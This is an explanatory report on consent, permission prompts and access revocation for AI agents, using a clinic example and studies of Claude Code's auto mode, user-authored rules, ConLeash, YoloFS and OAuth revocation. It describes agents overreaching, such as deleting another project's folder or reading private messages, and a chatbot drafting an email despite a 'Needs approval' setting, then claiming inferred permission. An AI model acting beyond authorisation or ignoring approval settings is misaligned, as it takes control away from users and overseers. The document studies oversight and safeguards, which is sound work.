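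This too is a proposal, though Shajari has built a prototype. The prototype covers only trading, and Shajari tested it in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests covered reducing the agent's authority, restoring it and rejecting out-of-date orders at a local gateway. Shajari does not claim that the results carry over to other fields or that the scheme prevents harm in general. The scheme also can't respond to a change that nobody detects, so in the clinic somebody would have to notice the handwriting.

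### Four changes at the clinic

Suppose the clinic can control the contractor's access in four ways. With one-time consent, the practice manager approves 90 days of access, and the gateway accepts the contractor's key until that period ends. With re-checking, the gateway compares each request with the clinic's current records. With repeated asking, the gateway prompts both the manager and the contractor every Monday to choose whether to continue. With free withdrawal, either of them can end access with one click, effective at the next request.

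| What changes | One-time consent | Re-checking | Repeated asking | Free withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contract ends on day 40 | Access runs to day 90 | Access stops at the next request, if someone has updated the records | Access stops on Monday, if the manager says no | Access stops when the manager clicks |
| A new version replaces the model | The contractor moves to the new version | The gateway refuses the new version, if the grant names the old one | Both may say yes without knowing about the change | Access continues unless someone notices and objects |
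| The contractor starts using the letters for another purpose | Access continues | Access continues, because the requests look the same | Access stops if the contractor admits it or the manager knows | Access stops if the manager finds out |
| The contractor no longer wants the agent to read letters | Access runs to day 90 | Access continues, because no recorded condition has changed | Access stops on Monday | Access stops when the contractor clicks |

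Re-checking works best for facts already in a record, such as an end date or a version name. It can't detect a change of mind until someone records it, and free withdrawal gives people a way to record it. A sensible clinic would therefore combine the two and ask for consent again only occasionally.

None of the four handles a change of purpose well. *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness*, a survey by Akaichi and Kirrane (2022), treats purpose as an ordinary condition, as when a marketing company may use data only for science. Van Binsbergen and colleagues, however, write that usage control systems do not address purpose. Both can be right, because a policy can state a purpose that the software cannot check, like the purpose entry in the clinic's grant.

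### The case against asking an agent's user only once

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop at which 30 experts discussed the risks of agents. It criticizes current consent mechanisms for treating permission as a single event between one person and one service, for one stated purpose. An agent may turn one instruction into many actions, involving services the user has never heard of, and may try something else if the first attempt fails.

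In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to book a restaurant. The agent gives the user's address to one provider, the booking fails, and the agent tries another restaurant, which the user might have preferred in the first place. The first provider still has the address. The example shows that one-time consent can permit more than the user had in mind, but checking consent again after the failed booking wouldn't have retrieved the address. A narrower initial grant that withheld the address until a restaurant had confirmed would have helped more.

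The case for continuous consent is stronger when agents pass work to each other. If the user withdraws consent halfway through, an agent further down the chain may assume it still has permission and continue. It would need to check again before acting, using up-to-date information. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that even revoking an OAuth token depends on how the change spreads between services.

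Jenkins and colleagues don't recommend asking the user about every decision, because they expect people to learn to click without reading, as they have with cookie banners. They base this on earlier work and ran no experiment on agents. They suggest asking when an agent departs from its expected course, and requiring the user to authenticate for sensitive decisions. They leave open where to set the threshold for asking. Zhang and Zhang's rules could help with part of this, since a new model version within the envelope wouldn't require asking again.

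One-time consent still has the advantage of being easy to understand and taking little effort. It suits short jobs, because conditions are unlikely to change before the work is done. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword a paragraph, for example, doesn't need a transition envelope. Park and Sandhu recommended ongoing control especially for relatively long-lived rights.

### What continuous checking costs

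Checking that consent still holds takes time. Gray and Cheriton calculated that on a network where a message and its reply took a tenth of a second, a ten-second lease slowed responses by 10.1% and a thirty-second lease by 3.6%, compared with a lease that never ended. These figures come from a 1980s file system, and a tenth of a second would usually be a smaller share of a request to a language model. The delays could still add up for an agent that makes hundreds of short calls to other services.

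Continuous control is also harder to design. *Specifying a Usage Control System* identifies difficulties with ongoing checks, obligations and events that happen at the same time. For instance, the clinic would have to decide what the gateway should do if the manager renews the contractor's permission at the same moment the contractor withdraws it.

A more serious drawback is that the gateway depends on the service that does the checking. If the gateway can't reach that service, it has to either *fail open*, letting requests through without a fresh answer, or *fail closed*, refusing them. If the clinic's system fails closed, a network fault can stop staff from processing urgent referrals. If it fails open, a contractor whose access should have ended can keep reading letters during the fault, and anyone who can cause a fault can avoid the check.

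Gray and Cheriton describe both approaches in the Andrew file system. Its prototype checked with the server every time. The revised version in effect used leases that never expired, which was faster but no longer guaranteed an up-to-date copy after a communications failure. Zhang and Zhang recommend failing closed when a change affects the safeguards themselves, such as the approval policy or the logging.

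A lease is a compromise between the two. The contractor's agent can continue through a short fault on the permission it already has, but loses access if the fault outlasts the lease. The clinic could grant a lease of a few hours for summarizing routine letters, and require the agent to confirm its permission again before sending anything outside the clinic. This seems better than one rule for everything, because a delayed summary and a wrongly disclosed letter do different amounts of harm.

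Continuous checks may also require continuous information about the user. The system needs the contractor's location to enforce a location rule, and a running record of when each person was last active to end the longest-idle session. A clinic that suspends access after ten idle minutes will also have a fairly good record of when the contractor takes breaks. Jenkins and colleagues warn that records kept for accountability can themselves become surveillance, and that a medical agent's audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. Park and Sandhu treated a usage log as an object that needs its own usage controls.

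## Does asking people repeatedly protect them better than asking once?

The clinic could require its contractor's agent to show the contractor a permission prompt before each action, such as opening a letter or sending a summary. Or the contractor could approve the whole job once at the start. Continuous consent requires neither, because software can check that a permission still holds without asking anyone.

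Repeated prompts protect people better than a single blanket approval, because someone who isn't asked about an action has no chance to refuse it. The size of the benefit varies widely. In the largest experiment, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven, and they stopped fewer as they saw more prompts. Frequent prompts also lead many people to switch them off, which has the same effect as blanket approval.

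### The precedent from phones

Early versions of Android listed the permissions an app wanted when someone installed it. Later versions ask while the app is running, for instance when a map first needs the phone's location. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why neither approach suits agents well. Asking at installation works only if the developer knows in advance what the program will need, and an agent often works this out during the task. Asking at run time works on phones because an app uses only a few resources, but an agent may need many pieces of information for one request.

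*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier Android research which found that people paid limited attention to permissions and had limited understanding of them, and that their willingness to share something depended on the context. The role of context supports run-time prompts, since a request for location is easier to judge with a map open. But a phone can ask about location once and remember the answer, so Android's move to run-time prompts is better evidence for asking at the right moment than for asking many times.

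### One dangerous command among many prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a separate AI model) decides whether each proposed action may go ahead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

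A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt didn't run that command, because only the text had changed.

The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands and still missed 110.

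Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, which could explain some of the decline.

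There are other reasons to treat the figures cautiously. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results in the article announcing that the product would become the default. The testers also had nothing to lose, because they worked in an environment made for the study and not on their own projects. A developer who could lose a week of unsaved work might read more carefully, but one with a deadline might read less. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who described having three hours to deliver something and not reading anything.

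The experiment also measured only how often the classifier failed to block commands it should have blocked, so an unusable classifier that refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some idea of how often the classifier blocks actions it should allow. The version it describes wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

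Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions where people approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work or habits. The sessions also came only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

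This evidence suggests that prompts in a long session don't usually get careful answers, although it doesn't show that the 13.6% figure is a reliable estimate for every developer.

### What people do with prompts at work

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. This rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since someone who read every word would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. The experiment is more informative because the right answer was known.

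When Claude instead presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, so they evidently don't approve everything. But a user might reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point rather than because it is dangerous, so the 39% and the 3% don't measure the same kind of vigilance. A plan does have the advantage of describing a whole task in language the user can compare with the original request.

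Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. Most of these rules were so broad that they in effect allowed any command. Some users will have had good reasons, such as running the agent on an isolated machine where it could do little damage.

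Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that prompts defeated the point of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

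About three-quarters of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% said they looked harder at unexpected requests. If they do what they say, a system that asks only about such actions would get better answers than one that also asks about every file it reads. However, people may well overestimate how carefully they read, and the sample came from professional contacts and online communities.

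### When people write the rules in advance

A person could also avoid repeated prompts by setting rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of sorting email and preparing for a trip.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had requested, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request (*overreach*), such as buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was travelling and reading the user's private messages.

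Yan compared three designs:

- With *per-action approval*, 34 participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With *automated review*, a model had already allowed eight of the actions, and 44 participants decided the other ten.
- With *standing rules*, 35 participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The system then applied those rules.

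Standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review after statistical adjustment. Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants completed nearly all the necessary actions under every design.

Participants set 140 rules, but 114 of them were "ask", which left the decision until the action arose. When the system then asked, they tended to say yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

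Most participants in the standing-rules group declined to decide once, so this isn't a test of asking once against asking repeatedly. Where they chose "never", the rules blocked 31 overreach actions but also 11 necessary ones. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked no necessary actions, since both private-data actions that day were overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known which actions would come up that day, so keeping the decision open was fairly reasonable.

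Participants with standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% under per-action approval, and they approved each of the seven actions at a higher rate. The groups being compared differ slightly, because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action were not asked about it. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already been careful, but Yan did not test this and does not claim to know why they approved more.

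The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the total time was not reliably shorter when Yan included the time spent setting them. The study lasted about eleven minutes and involved no real money or messages. The rules might save time over longer use, since people set a rule once and could benefit from it for months.

### Why the two experiments differ

Under per-action approval, Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. The two studies asked people to do quite different things:

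| | Anthropic | Yan |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 paid professional testers | 113 people from outside the software industry |
| Their job | Coding, with prompts as interruptions | Supervising an assistant, with decisions as the whole task |
| The prompt | A command | A description in ordinary language |
| What they should have refused | One clearly dangerous command | Seven of 18 actions |
| How often they refused it | 13.6% | 59.6% with per-action approval |
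| What automated review did | Blocked 89% itself | Sent all seven overreach actions to the user |

Yan's participants had better conditions for noticing a problem than the testers did. They had only 18 decisions to make, could read what each action would do and saw something questionable at least every few minutes. The testers saw one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones while trying to do something else. People probably check more attentively when they often find problems.

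The measures differ too. Nobody is likely to want an agent to run a command that wrecks their computer, but a traveller might be happy to buy a lounge pass they hadn't thought of. If the prompt describes the purchase and its price, a traveller who says yes is giving a new permission, not necessarily making an error. Under per-action approval, 30 of 34 participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, though only seven approved the public post about the trip. Yan's blocking rate therefore measures whether people keep an agent to its original task, and only partly whether they protect themselves from harm.

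In both experiments on automated review, a model noticed most or all of the actions it should have noticed, and people approved many of them. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged all seven overreach actions, plus three that were necessary. It could not block any of them, so participants made the final decision and blocked 53.9% of the overreach. Anthropic's classifier could refuse actions by itself. Giving a model the final decision seems right for erasing a disk but excessive for a lounge pass.

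### Approvals that cover a little more than one action

Existing products offer few options between prompting the user constantly and letting a model decide. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. ChatGPT's chat mode asked the user about every action that a permission setting covered, with no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

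The labels on the settings could also mislead. Michael and Roesner selected "Needs approval" for a tool in the Claude chatbot, but Claude created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, the chatbot's reply was that it had inferred permission from their request. Someone who chose that setting would reasonably expect to make the decision.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a research system designed to reuse approvals without making them unlimited. The usual "always allow" button covers everything a tool can do. If the clinic's contractor clicks it so that a file-search tool can look through the referrals folder, the tool can also search the payroll folder.

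For each action, ConLeash identifies where the input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effect the action has. The prompt then lets the user approve a narrower or broader scope, such as a single file or a whole folder. Later actions within that scope go ahead without a prompt, and anything outside it triggers a new one. Users can also write rules that later approvals can't override, such as never sending a certain file to anyone.

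In a study with 16 participants, people chose ConLeash's limited form of "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% for the ordinary "always allow" button. ConLeash could then allow 41.9% of actions based on an earlier approval. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" just to stop the prompts. If they do the same with ConLeash, some limits still apply.

Li and colleagues also collected and replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. They identified 291 points at which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. ConLeash detected 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode detected six, and an ordinary "always allow" detected none. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed this because it treated the deletion as a routine local operation.

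Auto mode's result of six out of 291 in Li and colleagues' test is consistent with its 89% in Anthropic's experiment, because auto mode looks mainly for actions that are dangerous in themselves, while Li and colleagues counted departures from earlier permission. They used the same definition of a boundary that they had built into ConLeash, so it is unsurprising that ConLeash did well. They describe the two systems as complementary.

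When ConLeash detects a crossing, it asks the user, but Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the overreach that their own "ask" rules sent back to them. The 16-person study of ConLeash shows that people will choose narrower approvals when these are available, and nearly all of the participants preferred the system. It doesn't show that they refused harmful actions more often. Testing that would take an experiment that hid dangerous requests among ConLeash's prompts.

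### Asking after the work instead of before

A prompt can fail even if someone reads it carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover lost personal documents, leaked passwords, and weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone.

The user's role in approving actions was a contributing factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the agent was running with automatic approval, often because the user did not want to answer hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt did not contain enough information for the user to decide. Some reports involved both. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but the user cannot tell from the name what the program will do, even after reading the prompt twice.

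These reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely post about an agent that asked permission and then worked properly. But they show that approval fatigue is only part of the problem. Zhong and colleagues found model mistakes in 168 reports and failures of the surrounding software in 218, including filters that blocked one delete command but not another with the same effect.

The YoloFS file system asks the user less before an action and more afterwards. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files while the agent edits, renames and deletes. At the end, the user sees a list of the changes and decides whether to accept them. YoloFS still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because once an agent has read a password, that can't be undone.

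On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less input from users. On another 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the changes had not yet reached the real files and the user could still reject them.

This suits the clinic's summaries, which a nurse could check in one batch at the end of the day. It would not help with an email the agent had already sent to another hospital, so the agent would still need permission before sending one. People may also approve the changes without reading them, particularly if the list is long. The advantage is that people answer only once, and they judge changes already made in a safe copy instead of guessing what a command will do.

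### Does a classifier's approval count as the user's consent?

When auto mode allows an action, no person has approved it. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards a bad decision. It is also meant to keep track of what the user has authorised. According to Anthropic, anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

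One argument for treating the use of auto mode as consent is that people often delegate decisions. A company director who authorises an office manager to buy supplies has consented to the purchases without seeing each invoice. A user who turns on auto mode, understands roughly what it will allow and can turn it off has done something similar. Asking before each command can also produce imperfect consent. When a developer approves a fiftieth prompt without reading it, it is hard to say that the click expresses a wish about that particular command.

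A system could also try to learn what each user wants. Wu and colleagues asked 205 participants which personal data they would let an agent share in various situations, and built a model that predicted their answers with 85.1% accuracy. Without any record of a person's earlier choices, accuracy was 66.9%, but a few examples improved it considerably. Accuracy reached 94.4% when the model made only its most confident predictions. When someone is tired of prompts, a good prediction may match what they want better than their own response to the next prompt.

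The argument against relying on predicted consent is that the person hasn't given it. If a model correctly guesses that a patient would agree to share her records, she still hasn't agreed, and she has lost the chance to decide otherwise. The 85.1% figure also means the model was wrong about one decision in seven, and it covered hypothetical choices about sharing data, not actions such as deleting or buying.

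Past approvals may be a poor basis for such predictions anyway. Salerno and colleagues warn that an approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a lasting preference. In Yan's experiment, participants answered questions about similar actions before the simulated day began. The standing-rules group later saw prompts for 56 overreach actions that they had earlier answered with "never", and approved 24 of them. A model that learned from the earlier answers would have refused all 56, while one that learned from the later approvals might have approved the next request. It isn't clear which model would better reflect what the user wanted.

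In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Li and colleagues showed 16 participants a case where auto mode approved an action but ConLeash would have asked first, and all 16 sided with ConLeash. The researchers had built ConLeash, but the participants gave a sensible reason for their choice, which was that they had set ConLeash's limits themselves.

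The strength of the argument from delegation also depends on how the user came to delegate. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026, with a notice for users who had never chosen a mode. On 22 October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Someone who sees the notice and carries on may have chosen auto mode or may have only dismissed another message, so the argument is much weaker for them than for someone who turned the mode on.

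Arguably, a user can consent to the classifier making decisions, which gives the agent permission to act but does not make each decision the user's own. A record should show whether the user or the classifier made the decision. If the contractor's agent sends a summary to the wrong hospital, the clinic would want to know whether the contractor approved sending it or a classifier that the contractor had switched on allowed it.

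## How is access withdrawn, and how long does withdrawal take to work?

When the contract ends on day 40, the practice manager can cancel the contractor's gateway key in about a minute. The contractor may still keep access for days, because somebody first has to notice that the contract has ended, and because some services go on accepting a credential after its grant has gone. The exposure window has three parts:

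exposure window = time to notice + time to decide + time to propagate

*Propagation* is the spread of a withdrawal from the place where someone records it to every service that has to refuse requests.

Suppose that a contract ends, two days pass before anyone tells the manager, the manager takes three hours to check the contract, and the document store then accepts the agent's token for another hour. The agent keeps its access for 52 hours after the contract ends. A five-minute token would shorten this by at most 55 minutes, or less than 2%. If the staff records triggered the withdrawal as soon as the contract ended, the first two delays would almost disappear, and the token's last hour would be most of what remained. The choice of mechanism therefore matters mainly to an organisation that quickly notices when access should end.

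### Disabling the account or key

An administrator can mark an account or key as disabled. If a service looks up the key on every request, the next request fails. The administrator has to know which keys exist and which services accept them, because access continues through any key or service they overlook.

Disabling an account also doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens its holder already has. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives the example of Azure DevOps, a service where programmers store and manage code. After sign-in, a user's browser holds a token that generally lasts an hour. If an administrator deletes the user's account, Azure DevOps may not respond until the token expires, up to an hour later, unless a further mechanism is in place.

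### Letting tokens expire

OAuth servers often issue two tokens. The access token opens the document store. The *refresh token* lasts longer, and the agent exchanges it for a new access token when the old one expires. Expiry ends the contractor's access only if the authorisation server refuses the next exchange. If nobody cancels the refresh token, the agent can keep getting a new access token every hour.

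With a 60-minute access token, the contractor keeps access for an average of 30 minutes after the clinic withdraws the grant, and for 60 minutes at most. The average assumes that the clinic is equally likely to withdraw the grant at any point in the token's life.

The document store can't shorten this delay by examining the token more closely. A self-contained token carries its scope, its expiry date and the authorisation server's signature. The store verifies the signature and reads the date without contacting another system. Withdrawing the grant changes a record on the authorisation server but doesn't change the token, so the store's check gives the same result until the token expires.

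A *reference token* is a string with no permissions written in it. The store has to send it to the authorisation server to find out what it allows, so the next lookup fails once the server deletes the token's record. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) describe both designs in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* and note that revoking a self-contained token immediately requires some additional communication between the two servers, which no standard covered when they wrote.

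### Revoking a named token

The standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues lets a program tell the authorisation server that it no longer needs a particular token. The program sends the token and its own credentials. The server checks that it issued the token to that program, then invalidates the token. The standard is intended for situations such as a person logging out or uninstalling an app.

The program that holds the token therefore has to send the revocation request, and in the clinic's case that program is the contractor's agent. The server refuses this request from anyone else, so the practice manager would need an administrator's control on the authorisation server instead. If the agent's developer never wrote the code that sends the request, or the contractor simply stops using the agent, its tokens stay valid until they expire.

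The effect of revocation also depends on which token the program asks to revoke. A server must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that it be able to revoke access tokens. If the server supports both, revoking a refresh token should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant. When a program revokes an access token, the server can revoke the refresh token too but doesn't have to, so an agent that gives up only its access token may still be able to get another with the refresh token.

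The server returns the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for one that was never valid, because the program could do nothing useful with an error. A program that sends a garbled copy of its token will therefore receive a success code while the real token keeps working.

### Asking the issuer whether a token is still valid

The document store can check with the authorisation server whether a token is still active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines this check, in which a service sends the token to the server and gets back a field called "active", set to true or false. The reply can also include the scope, the expiry time and the person who authorised the token. The method works for both self-contained and reference tokens, so a signed token keeps working after its grant is withdrawn only where the service relies on the signature alone.

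Here the service has to send the query, and the authorisation server has to check everything relevant, including whether anyone has revoked the token. If the server doesn't check for revocation, it will report a revoked token as active, and the store will open the letters.

A service that checks whether a token is still valid may keep the answer for a while to save traffic, so a revoked token can still work until the service checks again. Richer lets each designer decide how long to keep answers, but forbids services from reusing one after the token expires and suggests that highly sensitive systems keep none.

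The cost depends on how many people use the system. Suppose that the clinic shares its gateway with a hospital group, and that together they have 2,000 open sessions sending 200 requests a second:

| Arrangement | Average time left after withdrawal | Longest time left | Messages to the authorisation server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no other check | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | Fewer than 1 a second, for renewals |
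| Each session checked every 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | About 7 a second |
| Every request checked | None, after the withdrawal reaches the server | None | 200 a second |

Replacing hourly tokens with checks every five minutes removes up to 55 minutes of exposure and adds about six messages a second. Checking every request instead removes at most another five minutes and takes nearly 30 times as many messages. Checking every five minutes seems the better choice for routine summaries, but not necessarily for letters that an agent sends outside the clinic.

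### Sending a signal to every service

Most polling messages are wasted, because most sessions haven't changed since the last check. The authorisation server can instead notify services when a session changes. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how a *transmitter* delivers signed security messages to a *receiver*, either by pushing them or by letting the receiver collect them.

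A companion specification, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines the messages. They include one for a revoked session and others for events that might justify ending access, such as a changed password or a device that no longer meets the organisation's rules. The OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind both specifications, has approved them as final.

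The transmitter has to send the message, and the receiver has to have subscribed, accept the message and act on it. The framework lets each deployment decide whether to treat a message as background information, a mandatory order or something in between. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft of minimum requirements for compatible products, requires support for only one of three uses: revoked sessions, changed credentials or device compliance. A product could conform to the draft without handling session revocation, so the clinic would have to ask its vendors whether their products handle it.

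Messages can also be lost. While a stream of messages is paused, the transmitter should hold new ones for later but may drop some, and while the stream is disabled, the transmitter keeps none. If a document store receives no messages for a month, there may have been no revocations to process, or the connection may be broken. It can request a test message to find out which.

Microsoft uses this approach in Entra ID, its sign-in service for organisations. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that Entra ID and the services exchange security changes directly, so a service can refuse a token even if its signature and dates are still valid. The feature became generally available in January 2022. Microsoft aims for services to respond in near real time, but warns that a signal may take up to 15 minutes to reach them.

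Because Microsoft relies on signals, it lets these tokens last much longer. They can be valid for up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). Microsoft says in its documentation that this makes applications more stable without affecting security, but Office 365 IT Pros cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good.

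If a service misses the signal that access has been withdrawn and has no other way to find out, a 28-hour token keeps working for an average of 14 hours. An ordinary one-hour token keeps working for an average of 30 minutes. If every signal that arrives takes the full 15 minutes, the average exposure with 28-hour tokens would be longer than that if services missed more than about one signal in 55. Microsoft's signals may well be far more reliable than that, but a clinic that adopts long tokens needs to know how often its own services miss one.

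*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way to end all of a person's access at once. A security tool or an employer's sign-in service identifies the user to an authorisation server, without needing to hold any of that user's tokens. The server must then revoke the user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate access tokens but doesn't have to, because this may not be feasible with self-contained tokens.

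The clinic would have to send such a request to every authorisation server that had issued the contractor a token, and any server it missed would keep renewing the contractor's access. It also couldn't count on a server to accept the request, because Parecki's draft, which expired in August 2026, is not a formal standard.

### Why an accepted request is not a completed revocation

A server that follows Parecki's draft returns a success code once it has begun to revoke the tokens, possibly before it has finished. The server may also send a second message when it finishes, but the draft doesn't require this. That message would come from the server that issues tokens, so it wouldn't show whether the document store had stopped accepting them.

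Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, a paper from October 2026, set out what an organisation would need to know before it declared a revocation complete. They separate six stages:

- **C0:** the issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** the transmitter places a signed message in its queue.
- **C2:** the receiver acknowledges the message.
- **C3:** the receiver verifies and stores it.
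- **C4:** every gateway that could accept the permission installs the refusal and returns a receipt.
- **C5:** no forbidden action takes effect through any of those gateways during a stated period.

For a revoked permission e, a period W and the set G(e) of gateways that might accept it, they define completion as:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e), and for every gateway g in G(e), C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W)

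C1 to C3 are evidence of progress but don't appear in the formula. Liu and colleagues give a short proof that they can't establish whether a withdrawal is complete. Two cases can have identical records up to C3. In the first, every gateway then refuses the agent. In the second, the message never gets from the receiver to one gateway, which lets an action through. Anyone who looks only at the first four stages must give the same verdict in both cases, and "complete" would be wrong in the second.

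Their main experiment deliberately produced this failure. It used 16 cloud machines, with eight gateways in front of services that wrote files and database rows. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent revocations to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else running. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its four gateways kept accepting requests.

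With the connection cut, 112 of 225 calls still took effect in each of 30 rounds. None did when the connection worked, or after the researchers restored it. A second set of machines gave the same counts. The researchers had assigned 112 of the calls to the gateways they cut off, so the 49.78% failure rate follows from the design and does not measure how often such connections fail in practice.

Liu and colleagues also tested an agent running OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on ten tasks with files and databases, and revoked its permission after its first tool call. When delivery of the revocation worked, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused all of them. When the last connection was broken, it made 344 calls, also across 20 runs, and these caused 145 changes. Only 4 of 60 runs passed the benchmark's check, so the result is better evidence about stray actions than about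 useful work.

Liu and colleagues wrote a monitoring program that collects the gateways' receipts and compares them with independent records of what happened to the files and databases. They tested it on eight cases, only one of which was actually complete. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly declared completion in the other seven, a rule that stopped at C4 did so in five, and the monitor did so in none. The researchers designed the monitor and the cases together, so the monitor's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems.

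The monitor also covers only registered gateways during the monitoring period, and it relies on the issuer's evidence for the earliest stages. The experiments used one cloud region, an experimental Keycloak feature and software the researchers had mostly written themselves. Their central point doesn't depend on any of this, because the proof needs only one connection that can fail after the receiver has stored the message.

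The clinic could do a modest version of this by hand by listing every service that accepts the contractor's credentials, withdrawing the grant, and then trying the old credentials at each service with a harmless request. A refusal would show only that the server that answered had received the change, because a large service may run many servers behind one address.

### Leaked keys

An API key that a programmer leaves in public code can keep working long after it leaks, even if cancelling it takes a second. Many keys have no expiry date, so they work until their owners notice the leak and cancel them. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked credentials, reported in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* that 70% of the secrets leaked in 2022 were still active. This figure covers credentials of all kinds, not only keys to AI models, and GitGuardian sells tools for finding them.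 Still, the figure suggests that owners can take years to notice a leak and decide to act.

Deleting the key from the code doesn't cancel it, since anyone who copied it still has it and it may remain in the project's history. The owner has to create a new key, switch every program that uses the old one to it, and then cancel the old one at the provider. If the whole clinic shares a key and nobody remembers which programs use it, the manager may put off cancelling it for fear of stopping the referrals. Separate keys would shorten that delay.

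Short-lived access tokens don't help if a thief also steals the refresh token, because the thief can then request new access tokens as the contractor's agent would. Office 365 IT Pros describes a protection in Entra ID that ties tokens to one device, so that a copied refresh token should be useless elsewhere. Revocation doesn't replace this protection, and Lodderstedt and colleagues say that their standard is not generally meant as a defence against token theft.

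### Revoking the wrong people's access

In August 2026, a fault at OpenAI removed access from security researchers the company had already vetted for Daybreak, its programme for defensive work. Such mistakes do more damage when the revocation system is more powerful, because one wrong instruction quickly takes effect everywhere.

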